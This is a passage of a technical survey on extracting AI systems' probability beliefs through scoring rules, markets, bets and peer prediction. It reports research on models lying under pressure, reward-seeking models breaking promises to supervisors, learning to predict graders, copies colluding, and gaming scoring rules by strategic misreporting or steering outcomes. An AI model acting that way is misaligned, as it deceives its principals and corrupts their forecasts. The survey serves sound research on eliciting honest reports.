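# Trading-Based and Direct-Report Mechanisms for Extracting Beliefs from AI Systems

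## What it means to extract a belief from an AI system

Belief elicitation means getting someone to reveal how likely they think a claim is. Economists and statisticians developed it for people, usually by paying them in a way that rewards honest answers most. Researchers now apply the same tools to language models, which are AI systems that produce text and increasingly act on their own. Whoever asks the question and gives the reward is called the principal. The principal can ask the system for a probability, which is called a direct report, or can have the system trade and infer the probability from its trades.

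Suppose a principal wants to know what probability a model assigns to a program containing a serious bug. The model has read the code and assigns a probability of 0.30. An auditor will review the program tomorrow.

The simplest mechanism is to ask the model for a probability and score it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a bug as 1 and no bug as 0, so lower is better. If the model believes the probability of a bug is 0.30, reporting 0.30 scores 0.49 if the auditor finds a bug and 0.09 if not, for an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 0.50 scores 0.25 either way, and reporting 0.10 also has an expected score of 0.25, so the model does best by reporting what it believes.

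The principal could run a market instead. Suppose earlier traders have left the price at 0.50 and the model moves it to 0.30. After the audit, an automated market maker pays the model the improvement in score from the old price to the new one. Under the Brier score, the model gains 0.16 if there is no bug and loses 0.24 if there is. If it believes the probability of a bug is 0.30, its expected gain is 0.04.

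The model can also be given a bankroll of 100 dollars and allowed to buy contracts at 50 cents each that pay a dollar if the auditor finds no bug. If it stakes 40 dollars, a principal who knows that it maximises the expected logarithm of its bankroll (Kelly betting) can infer that it assigns a probability of 0.70 to "no bug".

The fourth mechanism, peer prediction, needs no auditor. The principal asks several models the same question and rewards each one according to how well its answer helps predict the others' answers.

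### Belief, honesty and accuracy

All four mechanisms assume that the system has a belief to extract. As a working definition, a system's belief is the probability that best predicts what the system says and does about an uncertain claim. If the model's belief about the bug is 0.30, it should state something near 0.30 when asked. It should also accept a bet on the bug at 4 to 1, which is worth taking at any probability above 0.20, and refuse one at even money.

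Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They treated the belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1, asked a model sixteen differently worded questions about each case, inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They also required that a higher number make the model more likely to choose the action that is better if the claim is true. Without such a restriction, a single real number could encode any behaviour, and the test would rule nothing out. Prediction worked well for the most capable models and much less well for small ones. A system can therefore have a belief in this sense to a greater or lesser degree, and that degree can be measured.

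In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for treating an agent's stated probability as its actual belief. The probability must summarise all the information the agent has about the claim that bears on its decisions, and the agent's choices must change when the probability changes. A model that reports 0.30 for every program but mostly blocks the release of the ones that turn out to be broken fails the first condition, because its decisions use information that the 0.30 leaves out.

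A rival approach is to look for beliefs inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) notes that decision theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have inferred people's beliefs from their choices, but argues that language models offer too little behaviour for this to work. It proposes searching a model's internal activations for a representation of truth, and counting it as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used in producing output. The objection about limited behaviour is weaker now that models trade on exchanges and write software. Looking inside may still reveal things that behaviour hides, but a principal can only pay for what the principal can observe, which under the mechanisms above is reports and trades. The behavioural definition therefore fits these mechanisms, and even someone who denies that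 models "really" believe anything can use it.

Honesty and accuracy are separate properties. A report is honest when it equals the model's belief, even if that belief doesn't fit the world. If 60% of programs like this one have serious bugs, a model that assigns a 0.30 probability to a serious bug and reports 0.30 is honest but badly wrong.

More accurate models are not necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a reason to state something false, then asked about the same fact in neutral questions to establish what they believed. It counted a lie when the earlier statement contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are now old and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction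 between accuracy and honesty still holds.

Mechanisms differ in what they reward. The Brier score favours an honest report on any single question, whatever the belief is, and over many questions it also rewards forecasters for having more accurate beliefs. In a market, a trader profits only by being right where the price is wrong, so a model whose belief matches the price of 0.50 earns nothing by being honest about it. Peer prediction rewards a relation between answers, so a group whose members share a false belief can score well.

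### What counts as a payment

Herrmann and Levinstein's second objection was aimed directly at bets and scoring rules. A language model can't receive money, and it's unclear that it would care about money if it could. The strength of this objection depends on what the payment is.

In training, a reward takes the place of payment. It is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The model does not need to receive or want anything for this to work. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the confidence and that 1 or 0. They proved that the expected reward is highest when the model gives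 the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's actual chance of being right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone.

That is a large improvement, but the peak in the proof is at the *real* chance of success. This kind of training pushes the model towards accuracy, and we can't tell from a good calibration figure whether the model learned to report a belief it already had or acquired a better one.

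Another problem is that the reward in the bug case depends on the auditor's verdict, and auditors miss bugs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) works through almost the same example, in which a model learns to judge code from a human engineer's labels. Every label in the training set is correct, so a policy that gives the model's best guess about the code earns the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two policies diverge only later, on code with a failure too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, and the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training data, the method may produce the agent that predicts the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable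 agent ends up predicting the evaluator.

A second kind of payment exists only as words in the prompt. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks from experimental economics, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudokus. Average accuracy was 68.6% when models were told they would earn 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when they were told there would be no bonus. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar null result in four other tasks, where verbal incentives did not change the agents' behaviour without a matching change in the actual reward or decision rule.

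Stakes described in a prompt can affect a model's choices. When Smolin and Wilder wrote betting odds into their prompts, the strongest model's choices followed the odds closely. A plausible reading is that a described payoff defines the problem for capable models to solve, but the promise of money doesn't make them try harder. Described stakes can therefore still be useful for belief elicitation, because a model's answer to a specified bet can be informative even if the payment doesn't motivate it.

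The third sort is a real bankroll that persists from one decision to the next. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 10,000 dollars each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. After 57 days the models had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The losses had some effect on the models, since a smaller account can place only smaller bets. But the set-up had no training step, so a model could learn from a loss only through its notes and trading record. A principal can also infer a system's beliefs from a bankroll only if the system uses it. One newer model, tested for three days with simulated money, made no trades on Kalshi, which left very little from which to infer its beliefs.

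### When a theorem about incentives applies

Proofs that a mechanism rewards honesty assume that the participant chooses whichever option has the highest expected payment according to its own beliefs. This is a fair approximation for a person who wants money. It can also hold for an AI system, either because training has shaped the system's behaviour to earn the payment or because the system represents the payment and pursues it. If neither is true, the theorem is still valid, but it cannot be used to predict the system's behaviour.

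Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, warned against assuming that a system trained with reward will seek reward. Reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a network rewarded for putting away trash may end up disposed to put away trash, with no interest in reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that several motivations can fit the same rewarded behaviour. A system might seek reward for its own sake, seek it as a means to some long-run goal, or have several narrower drives that happen to score well. A system with any of these motivations could report honest probabilities throughout training and behave differently afterwards.

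In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly measured how changing a model's beliefs about its grader affects its behavior. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. They then put the copies in a situation where finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late snapshot, the copy trained on the task-completion documents broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained on the honesty documents. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

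This is evidence that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can produce systems that act on what they think earns reward, and that this tendency can grow with further training. Such a system is closer to the participant that incentive theorems assume, but it pursues the reward it expects, which may differ from the one the principal announces. If the principal announces a Brier score but the model has come to expect that graders like confident answers, its report would follow that expectation.

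### Copies, and whose belief it is

Copies of a model are instances that have the same weights but run separately, possibly with different information. They are a natural way to fill a market with traders. In the experiments in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), eight of the twelve trading teams consisted of three traders running the same model, and each trader received private signals about a yes-or-no question.

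Copies of a model with the same weights can hold different beliefs, because a model's output depends on its context, the text available to it. One copy may have a program's test results in its context while another has only the code. Copies that start with the same context also diverge as they reason, because a model generates its reasoning partly at random. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

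In the behavioural sense, a belief belongs to an instance at a particular point in its reasoning, and "the model's belief" is shorthand for whatever its instances have in common. A principal who asks one copy for an estimate and gives another a bankroll to trade with may find that they disagree, even though neither misreported its belief. If one copy does both, its first answer can influence its second, so Yamin and colleagues kept the two tasks in separate contexts.

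The mechanism's wording is also part of the context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend far more on context than human beliefs do, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Telling a model that it is a trader with money at risk might therefore change the belief that the trade was supposed to reveal.

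### Three tests for a mechanism

The first test is whether the reward is belief-tracking. Suppose a system believes an event has probability *p* and reports or trades as if the probability were *r*. The reward is belief-tracking if its expected value, calculated using *p*, is highest when *r* = *p*. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between report and outcome, passes this test. A penalty equal to the unsquared distance fails. If the system's belief is 0.30, reporting 0.30 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting zero gives an expected penalty of only 0.30.

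A system can also earn the reward without having the belief. If one program in ten has a serious bug, a model that answers 0.10 every time without reading the code averages a Brier score of 0.09, which looks respectable. A trader can even guarantee a profit. If one market sells a contract on "bug" for 40 cents and another sells "no bug" for 50, buying both costs 90 cents and returns a dollar whatever the auditor finds. The trader makes 10 cents, but the principal learns nothing about the program from these trades.

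The last test is whether copies can gain by acting jointly. Copies tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters, even when each copy is honest. In collusion, by contrast, the participants choose their reports or trades together to raise their total reward or mislead the principal. If a principal rewards models simply for agreeing with each other, they can all answer "no bug" to every program and receive the full reward. Copies may not need to communicate to do this, since each can work out what the same weights would do with the same prompt.

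## Stated probabilities scored against what happens

Meteorologists developed scoring rules in the 1950s to reward honest forecasts and compare forecasters' accuracy. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. It is proper if reporting your true belief gives the best expected score, whatever that belief is, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that there are infinitely many strictly proper rules, because any strictly convex function generates one. Work on language models mostly uses two of them, the Brier score and the log score.

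### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. Under the Brier score the loss is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects to lose

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The second term is the squared difference between the report and the belief, so it is zero only when *r* = *p*. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25.

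The first term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the loss that remains even when the forecaster is honest. It is largest when *p* is 1/2 and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The proof works because the forecaster normally cannot affect this term. Several of the failures described below happen because the forecaster can change *p* or choose which *p* is scored.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope in *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = *p*. The two rules differ in how they treat other reports. For a belief of 0.7:

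| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | −0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.2125 | −0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | −1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | minus infinity |

Under both rules, the expected score changes very little near the honest report. A forecaster who believes 0.70 but reports 0.75 adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, about 1% of the expected loss from reporting honestly. A model with even a slight reason to sound more confident could therefore do so with almost no penalty. The principal would also struggle to notice, because if events happen 70% of the time, the gap in average score between always reporting 0.70 and always reporting 0.75 reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,300 events.

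The choice of scoring rule also affects which forecaster looks more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51. The forecaster who reports 0.51 has the better expected Brier score, but the one who reports 0.9 has the better expected spherical score, even though both rules are strictly proper.

A raw Brier score means little without a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search tools or background material. On the later questions, a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored about 0.216. Four Claude models from the second half of 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and a small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the constant. Newer models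 with search tools might do much better, but the constant is still the right baseline for them.

Many papers report calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of answers with similar confidence. It is easy to read but isn't a proper score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the base rate can have a calibration error of zero while knowing nothing about any particular question.

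### Scores as training rewards

A language model can be trained with a proper score as its reward. The model answers a question several times, each time writing out its reasoning and a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores each probability. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies this to live events, with the negative Brier score as the reward and −1, the worst possible score, for any output without a valid probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same score to train agents that forecast a question on several successive dates. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), training on resolved events improved the Brier score of the open model Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error.

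Those figures compare a trained model with the same model before training, so some of the gain may come from practice at forecasting. A better test of the reward is to train two models on the same questions, rewarding one with a proper score and the other for correctness alone. A correctness reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a model can claim to be certain without lowering its reward.

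Damani and colleagues ran this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the passages needed to answer them so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model trained on correctness plus the Brier score had a far lower calibration error than the model trained on correctness alone (0.03 against 0.37) and was almost as accurate (62.1% against 63.0%). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the prompt to think about uncertainty. Giving that prompt to the correctness-trained model lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, and taking it away from the other model raised its error to 0.09.

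In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the log score to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to rate its confidence. The model first answered a trivia question, then rated its confidence in that fixed answer from 0 to 10. Only the rating earned a reward. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers limited how close to 0 or 1 the scored confidence could be. Compared with the untrained model, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and accuracy stayed at 63%.

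Fixing the answer first matters a lot. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a model choose its answer and its confidence together and rewarded it with the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets. The formula above explains why. A model that gives its best answer and honestly reports a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.24. A model that answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is also being honest, since it is certain to be marked wrong, and it has no loss, but it gives the principal no answer.

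Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this by giving 1 for a correct answer. An honest model with a chance *p* of being right then expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so its best strategy is to give the best answer available. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On those questions the model does better by being deliberately wrong.

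Tan and colleagues tested the doubled penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the hardest questions in a modified version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 21.0% after training on correctness alone, 20.3% with the penalty at its normal weight, and 9.6% with the penalty doubled. Between training on correctness alone and training with the doubled penalty, accuracy on easy questions fell from 62.7% to 53.0%, a much smaller proportional drop, as the formula would suggest. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models.

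This problem doesn't arise when the principal chooses the claim. A model asked whether a particular program has a bug can't substitute an easier question. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) follows this logic, using only the Brier score for yes-or-no forecasts and adding a reward for accuracy when the model has to write its own answer.

The learning algorithm can also remove a proper score's incentive to report accurate probabilities. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs on the same question. In its standard form, it then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's reports cluster around 0.8. When the event happens, the higher reports score slightly better than the lower ones, and when it doesn't, they score much worse. That difference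 in size should pull the reports back to 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes about equally strong, and since the upward push comes 70% of the time, the reports drift towards 1.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO to predict random yes-or-no outcomes were highly overconfident, while two other algorithms produced well-calibrated models from the same log-score reward. Tan and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a forecast against one realised outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises whatever happened.

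### Prizes for the top rank

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score itself. Many competitions rank people by a proper score and give the prize to whoever comes first.

Witkowski and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a single event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which by her own estimate is 20% of the time. If she reports above 0.9 instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%. This also happens in real contests. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, run by the data-science site Kaggle, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the submission most likely to win a prize.

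The gain from distorting forecasts shrinks with more questions and rivals but doesn't disappear. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knows the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions and faces 30 competitors. Honest forecasts put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two to 17.3%.

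Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster in a contest may gain by reporting more moderate probabilities than she believes, however many events there are, much as a team that is ahead plays safe. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better.

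AI developers can create the same distortion unintentionally. If a developer trains fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best Brier score on twenty questions, an overconfident version that got lucky has a good chance of being kept, even if none of the versions forecasts strategically. Sempere and Lawsen make a similar point about people, whose forecasts can drift towards whatever a platform rewards without any conscious decision to game it.

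Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do just as well. They instead award the prize by lottery. Each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning, which then goes up or down by 1/*n* times the difference between her score and the average score of the others. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Honesty is optimal again because her chance of winning is a proper score plus something she can't control.

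In the two-forecaster example, with the Brier score turned into a reward, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 0.95. Honesty now improves her chances, but only slightly, and the prize goes almost at random. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over many independent events, it almost always picks the best forecaster. It guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the events, and their rivals' reports on them, are unrelated.

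Sempere and Lawsen show that, even without a prize, a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score has an incentive to skip hard questions. Someone averaging 0.16 should avoid any event with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected score on it, *p*(1 − *p*), would be above 0.16.

They also found that several forecasting platforms had made the Brier score improper by averaging each forecaster's score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". An early forecast then counts in full if the event happens, but for only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 10% gets the best expected score by initially reporting 74%. Weighting every question by its full planned length makes the score proper again.

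### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that *p* is fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who stipulated that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. The assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts but much less so for forecasts of a bank failure, or for any forecast that someone requests in order to act on it. Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative.

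Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 0.3 + 0.5*r* when a trusted model publicly forecasts failure with probability *r*. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, which makes the chance of failure 0.6 and gives an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the model instead announces that the bank will certainly fail, the chance of failure rises only to 0.8, so the forecast is inaccurate, but the expected loss falls to 0.20. The inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the loss, while the more predictable outcome reduces the rest of it from 0.24 to 0.16.

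In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when forecasts affect outcomes, the reports that maximise the expected score usually differ from what the forecaster believes after making them. For yes-or-no events, if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, they show how to design a rule whose best report is as close as desired to one the forecaster still believes after making it. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) proposes a simple class of rules for yes-or-no events that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome, within a model that allows for audits.

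Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Predicting 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while predicting 20% withholds the care, which leaves the risk at 90%. Predicting exactly 70% gets the best expected score, even though the patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% risk of death. The expected Brier loss is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any prediction above 70%.

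Training on past events doesn't directly reward this kind of steering, since a model's predictions can't change what has already happened, but Hudson lists other ways it could appear. A model might learn to choose its predictions by calculating their expected score, and keep doing so once its predictions can affect events. Developers or markets might also select the models with the best records, including models that achieved those records by influencing events.

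### Joint scoring rules

The hospital could do better by asking for the risk both with and without extra care. A forecast that assumes a particular treatment can't change its own outcome by changing the treatment. The hospital then picks the treatment with the lower predicted risk and scores only that forecast, since it never learns what would have happened with the other treatment.

This creates a new reason to lie. If the model honestly reports a 20% risk with care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care and the model's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model instead claims that care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care, so the false forecast is never tested. The model is then scored only on its honest forecast of 90%, and its expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no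 general solution with a single forecaster, as long as the principal always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If two forecasters both know the true risk *p* of the chosen treatment and report *r*₁ and *r*₂, the *p*(1 − *p*) terms cancel. The first forecaster's expected payment is then (*r*₂ − *p*)² − (*r*₁ − *p*)², which depends only on the two errors. Neither forecaster gains from a more predictable outcome, because it raises the other's score by the same amount.

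When the models disagree, the hospital in the main version uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one model reports that care raises the risk to 95% and the other's honest forecast is 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the dishonest model's expected loss to its rival is 0.56. Understating a risk also fails. A model that reports a 5% risk without care can get the care withheld, but that forecast is then scored against its rival's 90%.

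Hudson proves that under this arrangement honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, and that in every equilibrium the principal takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. Honesty is strictly best only for the action the principal takes, so forecasters may still be wrong about the rejected options, although a rival can exploit a large enough error. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form achieve these results, so a principal is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

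The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they don't, a forecaster can again gain by steering the decision. When only one of two models has read the trial data on a treatment, that model can expect to outscore its rival only if the hospital uses the treatment, so it has an incentive to make the treatment look slightly better than it is. The expected score is so flat near the honest report that exaggerating by two percentage points would worsen it by just 0.0004.

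The other assumption is that each forecaster chooses its report while treating the others' reports as fixed. Copies of a model fit the first assumption well, since they can easily share the same information, but they may violate the second. If both copies claim that care raises the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it and each copy receives zero, the same as if both had reported honestly. One copy could do better by changing its report alone, but copies that reason identically may both misreport or both tell the truth.

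In Hudson's experiments, a small neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions in an artificial environment, and a simulated principal acted on its predictions. When the network was trained on its own score, it became more accurate about the actions the principal took but much less accurate about the rest, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training against a copy of itself, the network kept getting more accurate and the principal's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed steering that a network had already learned.

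In these experiments, the training algorithm treated the copy's predictions as constants whenever it updated the network, which built in the independence that the theorem requires. This method is practical for training, but it doesn't guarantee that a deployed language model would treat its copy's report as fixed when reasoning about what the copy will say.

### When the outcome stays unknown

The main limitation of these rules is that they all need an outcome to score against. A principal may most want a probability for something nobody will ever check, such as whether a plan would have caused harm if carried out. Hudson's rules have this limitation because nobody observes the results of the rejected actions. If a human judge's verdict replaces the outcome, the model learns to predict the judge, which is the problem Friedl and colleagues identified. Peer prediction needs no outcome, but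 it has other weaknesses.

An outcome that arrives late can be nearly as bad. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster who expected a question to earn him many points if it resolved "yes". A "no" would probably take five years, by which time he didn't expect to care about his score. A model trained on a question that resolves in five years gets no reward from it until then.

The obvious workaround is to train on questions with known answers and hope that honest reporting carries over to the rest. The evidence so far is mixed. When Damani and colleagues tested their model on six datasets it hadn't trained on, its calibration error was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 of a model trained on correctness alone but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on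 trivia, which cut its calibration error on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11 but didn't improve it on common-sense questions (0.28 before training, 0.29 after). The researchers could measure these errors because they knew the answers, but when a question never resolves, the principal can't tell which of these results applies.

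## Whether models' stated probabilities match their bets and decisions

A principal who can't check an outcome can still check whether a model acts on the probability it states, for instance by offering it a bet. But asking for a probability takes much less work than running a market, so for a single model, betting is worthwhile mainly if the bets reveal something that the stated probability doesn't.

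### What a bet can add

A perfectly consistent forecaster's bets reveal nothing beyond its stated probability. Suppose there is a separate bet for every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, which wins 1 − *t* if the event happens and loses *t* if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes the event has probability *p* expects to gain *p* − *t*, so the bet is worth taking whenever *p* is above *t*.

Suppose a forecaster reports *r*, and the principal enters it in every bet with a threshold below *r*. Its total winnings over all thresholds are *r* − *r*²/2 if the event happens and −*r*²/2 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens, which is 1 minus twice the winnings, and *r*² if it doesn't, which is −2 times the winnings. Reporting a probability under the Brier score therefore amounts to placing all these bets at once. A single bet shows only whether the belief is above or below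 one threshold.

An action with unknown payoffs shows even less about a model's beliefs. A model that blocks a program's release might treat a bug as likely, or as unlikely but very harmful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that the same choice can be consistent with different beliefs if the losses differ.

So bets can help only if a model's stated probability differs from the belief behind its choices, and whether it does is an empirical question.

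### Two tests that assume nothing about preferences

Yamin and colleagues turned their two conditions for a genuine belief report into tests that work without knowing the model's preferences. One test checks whether the model's action helps predict the outcome once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model reports a 0.30 probability of a bug for each of 100 programs, and 30 of them have bugs. It blocks 40 programs, of which 24 have bugs, and releases 60, of which 6 have bugs. An observer who sees only the reports can do no better than forecast 0.30 every time, for a Brier score of 0.21. If the observer also sees the decisions, forecasting 0.60 for blocked programs and 0.10 for released ones lowers the score to 0.15, so the model fails the test.

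The other test checks whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. With two actions, the model should block a larger share of programs at higher reported probabilities. With three or more, the researchers look for any set of relative payoffs under which the choices move steadily towards actions that are worth more if the event happens. Both tests are necessary, because a model that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass the first.

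Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated number. Such an agent favours actions with higher expected value but may choose with some randomness. A model that misreported its belief and then acted as if the false number were true would also pass, so passing doesn't rule out deception.

The tests covered four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each of 200 patients per task, the model gave a probability in one context and, in another, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

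All 16 combinations of task and model failed the first test, but the size of the failure varied a lot. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the other three models. Llama failed worst on diabetes, with a reduction of about 30%, compared with less than 1% for each of the other models. Averaged across models, the reduction was largest on heart disease, at 16%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures.

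Results on the second test were better. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations. In six more, the results were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction but may have stayed flat. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

A model can fail the first test without withholding information. If its belief is 0.30 but its reports scatter between 0.20 and 0.40, a decision made separately from the same belief will contain information that the noisy report lost. The principal could then improve the estimate without a bet, by asking the plain question several times and averaging the answers. Rounding reports to the nearest ten percent also loses information that a separate decision would contain.

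### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder infer one hidden number from many answers, using a method that allows for this noise. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The sixteen answers about each case consisted of one numerical probability, two multiple-choice judgments of likelihood, and thirteen yes-or-no decisions.

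Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second made the penalty for missing a case four times the penalty for screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected points should act once the probability reaches 20% in all three. The other sets used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

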